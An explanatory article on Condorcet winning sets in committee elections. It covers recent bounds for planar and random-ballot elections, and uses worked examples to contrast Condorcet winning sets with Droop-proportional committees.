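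A list of ballots would be enough to prove that some election needs a Condorcet winning set of four members. Epoch AI's *Condorcet Winning Sets* poses finding such an election as an open problem, and a program will check submissions by testing every set of three. The problem was still marked as unsolved in August 2026.

### Voters on a map, and voters at random

The bound improves if voters and candidates have positions on two issues and each voter prefers nearer candidates. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (de Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) proves that four members suffice for a Condorcet winning set when distance is measured in a straight line.

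Four candidates also suffice if voters add up the differences on the two issues, or look only at the larger one. The published abstract of *The Condorcet dimension of metric spaces* still gives three for these cases, but de Azevedo and Hennebelle note that a later version corrects it to four. They show that three do suffice for these two distances if the voters are choosing from among themselves, as when a department elects a committee of its own members. The proof uses the fact that any finite set of points in the plane includes three points such that every upright rectangle containing more than half the set contains at least one of the three.

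In a cycle of six candidates, five-sixths of voters can prefer the same rival to whoever wins, and longer cycles push that share towards one. If voters and candidates are points in a plane and voters prefer candidates closer to them in straight-line distance, there is always a winner for whom the share is at most two-thirds. This limit doesn't hold for elections in general, because any set of ballots can be represented this way in a space with enough dimensions.

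Random ballots don't usually require large winning sets either. *Winning in the Limit* (2026) studies elections in which a large, fixed number of voters rank the candidates at random and the number of candidates grows without limit. A θ-winning set of k members then almost certainly exists if θ is below (k−1)/k, and almost certainly doesn't if θ is above it. Three members are therefore nearly always enough for a majority.

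The upper limit arises because at least one committee member is the favourite, within the committee, of n/k voters or more. With so many candidates, some outsider almost certainly beats that member on all but one of those voters' ballots. About a Hare quota of voters therefore prefers that outsider to the whole committee. This is more than a Droop quota, so a locally stable committee almost certainly doesn't exist.

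Public elections have far fewer candidates and more agreement among voters. Nearly all the Scottish council elections that McCune and colleagues recounted for two seats had a Gehrlein-stable pair, and every such pair is a Condorcet winning set.

### A majority-proof set is not a proportional committee

Suppose 100 voters fill five seats. Of these, 51 rank the candidates of party A first, from A1 to A5, and 49 do the same for party B. The Droop quota is 16⅔, so Droop proportionality gives party A three seats and party B two. All of the following are Condorcet winning sets:

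| Committee | Most voters who prefer one outsider to every member |
| --- | --- |
| A1, A2, A3, A4, A5 | 49 |
| A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 | 0 |
| A1, B1, B2, B3, B4 | 0 |
| A1 and four candidates whom everyone ranks last | 49 |

A1 is the Condorcet winner, so every set that contains A1 passes the test, and the other four seats can go to anyone. The definition guarantees one seat to a solid coalition with more than half the voters. Committees that achieve the proved share of 0.465 do slightly better, because they give a seat to any solid coalition with more than 46.5 per cent of the voters. With five seats, Droop proportionality would guarantee such a coalition at least two.

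Conversely, a committee can satisfy Droop proportionality without being a Condorcet winning set. Suppose there are two seats and ten blocs of ten voters, and each bloc ranks its own favourite first, E second and no one else. No solid coalition reaches the quota of 33⅓, and STV elects two of the favourites, although 80 voters prefer E to both.

Song and colleagues think it unreasonable to judge a large committee only by each voter's favourite member. If a conference accepts 20 papers, a rejected author will want to know how their paper compares with the typical accepted paper, not the best one. They define a stricter test, in which each voter compares a candidate outside the committee with their t-th favourite member of it. A committee passes if at most a share α of the voters prefer any given outsider.

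This implies a degree of proportionality. Suppose a solid coalition has more than a share α of the voters, and one of its candidates loses. At least one voter in the coalition must then prefer t winners to that loser. Those winners must all be the coalition's own candidates, so it has at least t seats.

Such sets always exist, but they can be large. For t = 2 and α = ¼, the theorem guarantees a set of 38 members, so a coalition of just over a quarter of the voters may be sure of only two of the 38 seats. As t grows, the necessary size approaches t/α, and the coalition's guaranteed share of the seats approaches its share of the votes. But each set gives this guarantee for only one chosen coalition size, while Droop proportionality covers coalitions of every size at once.
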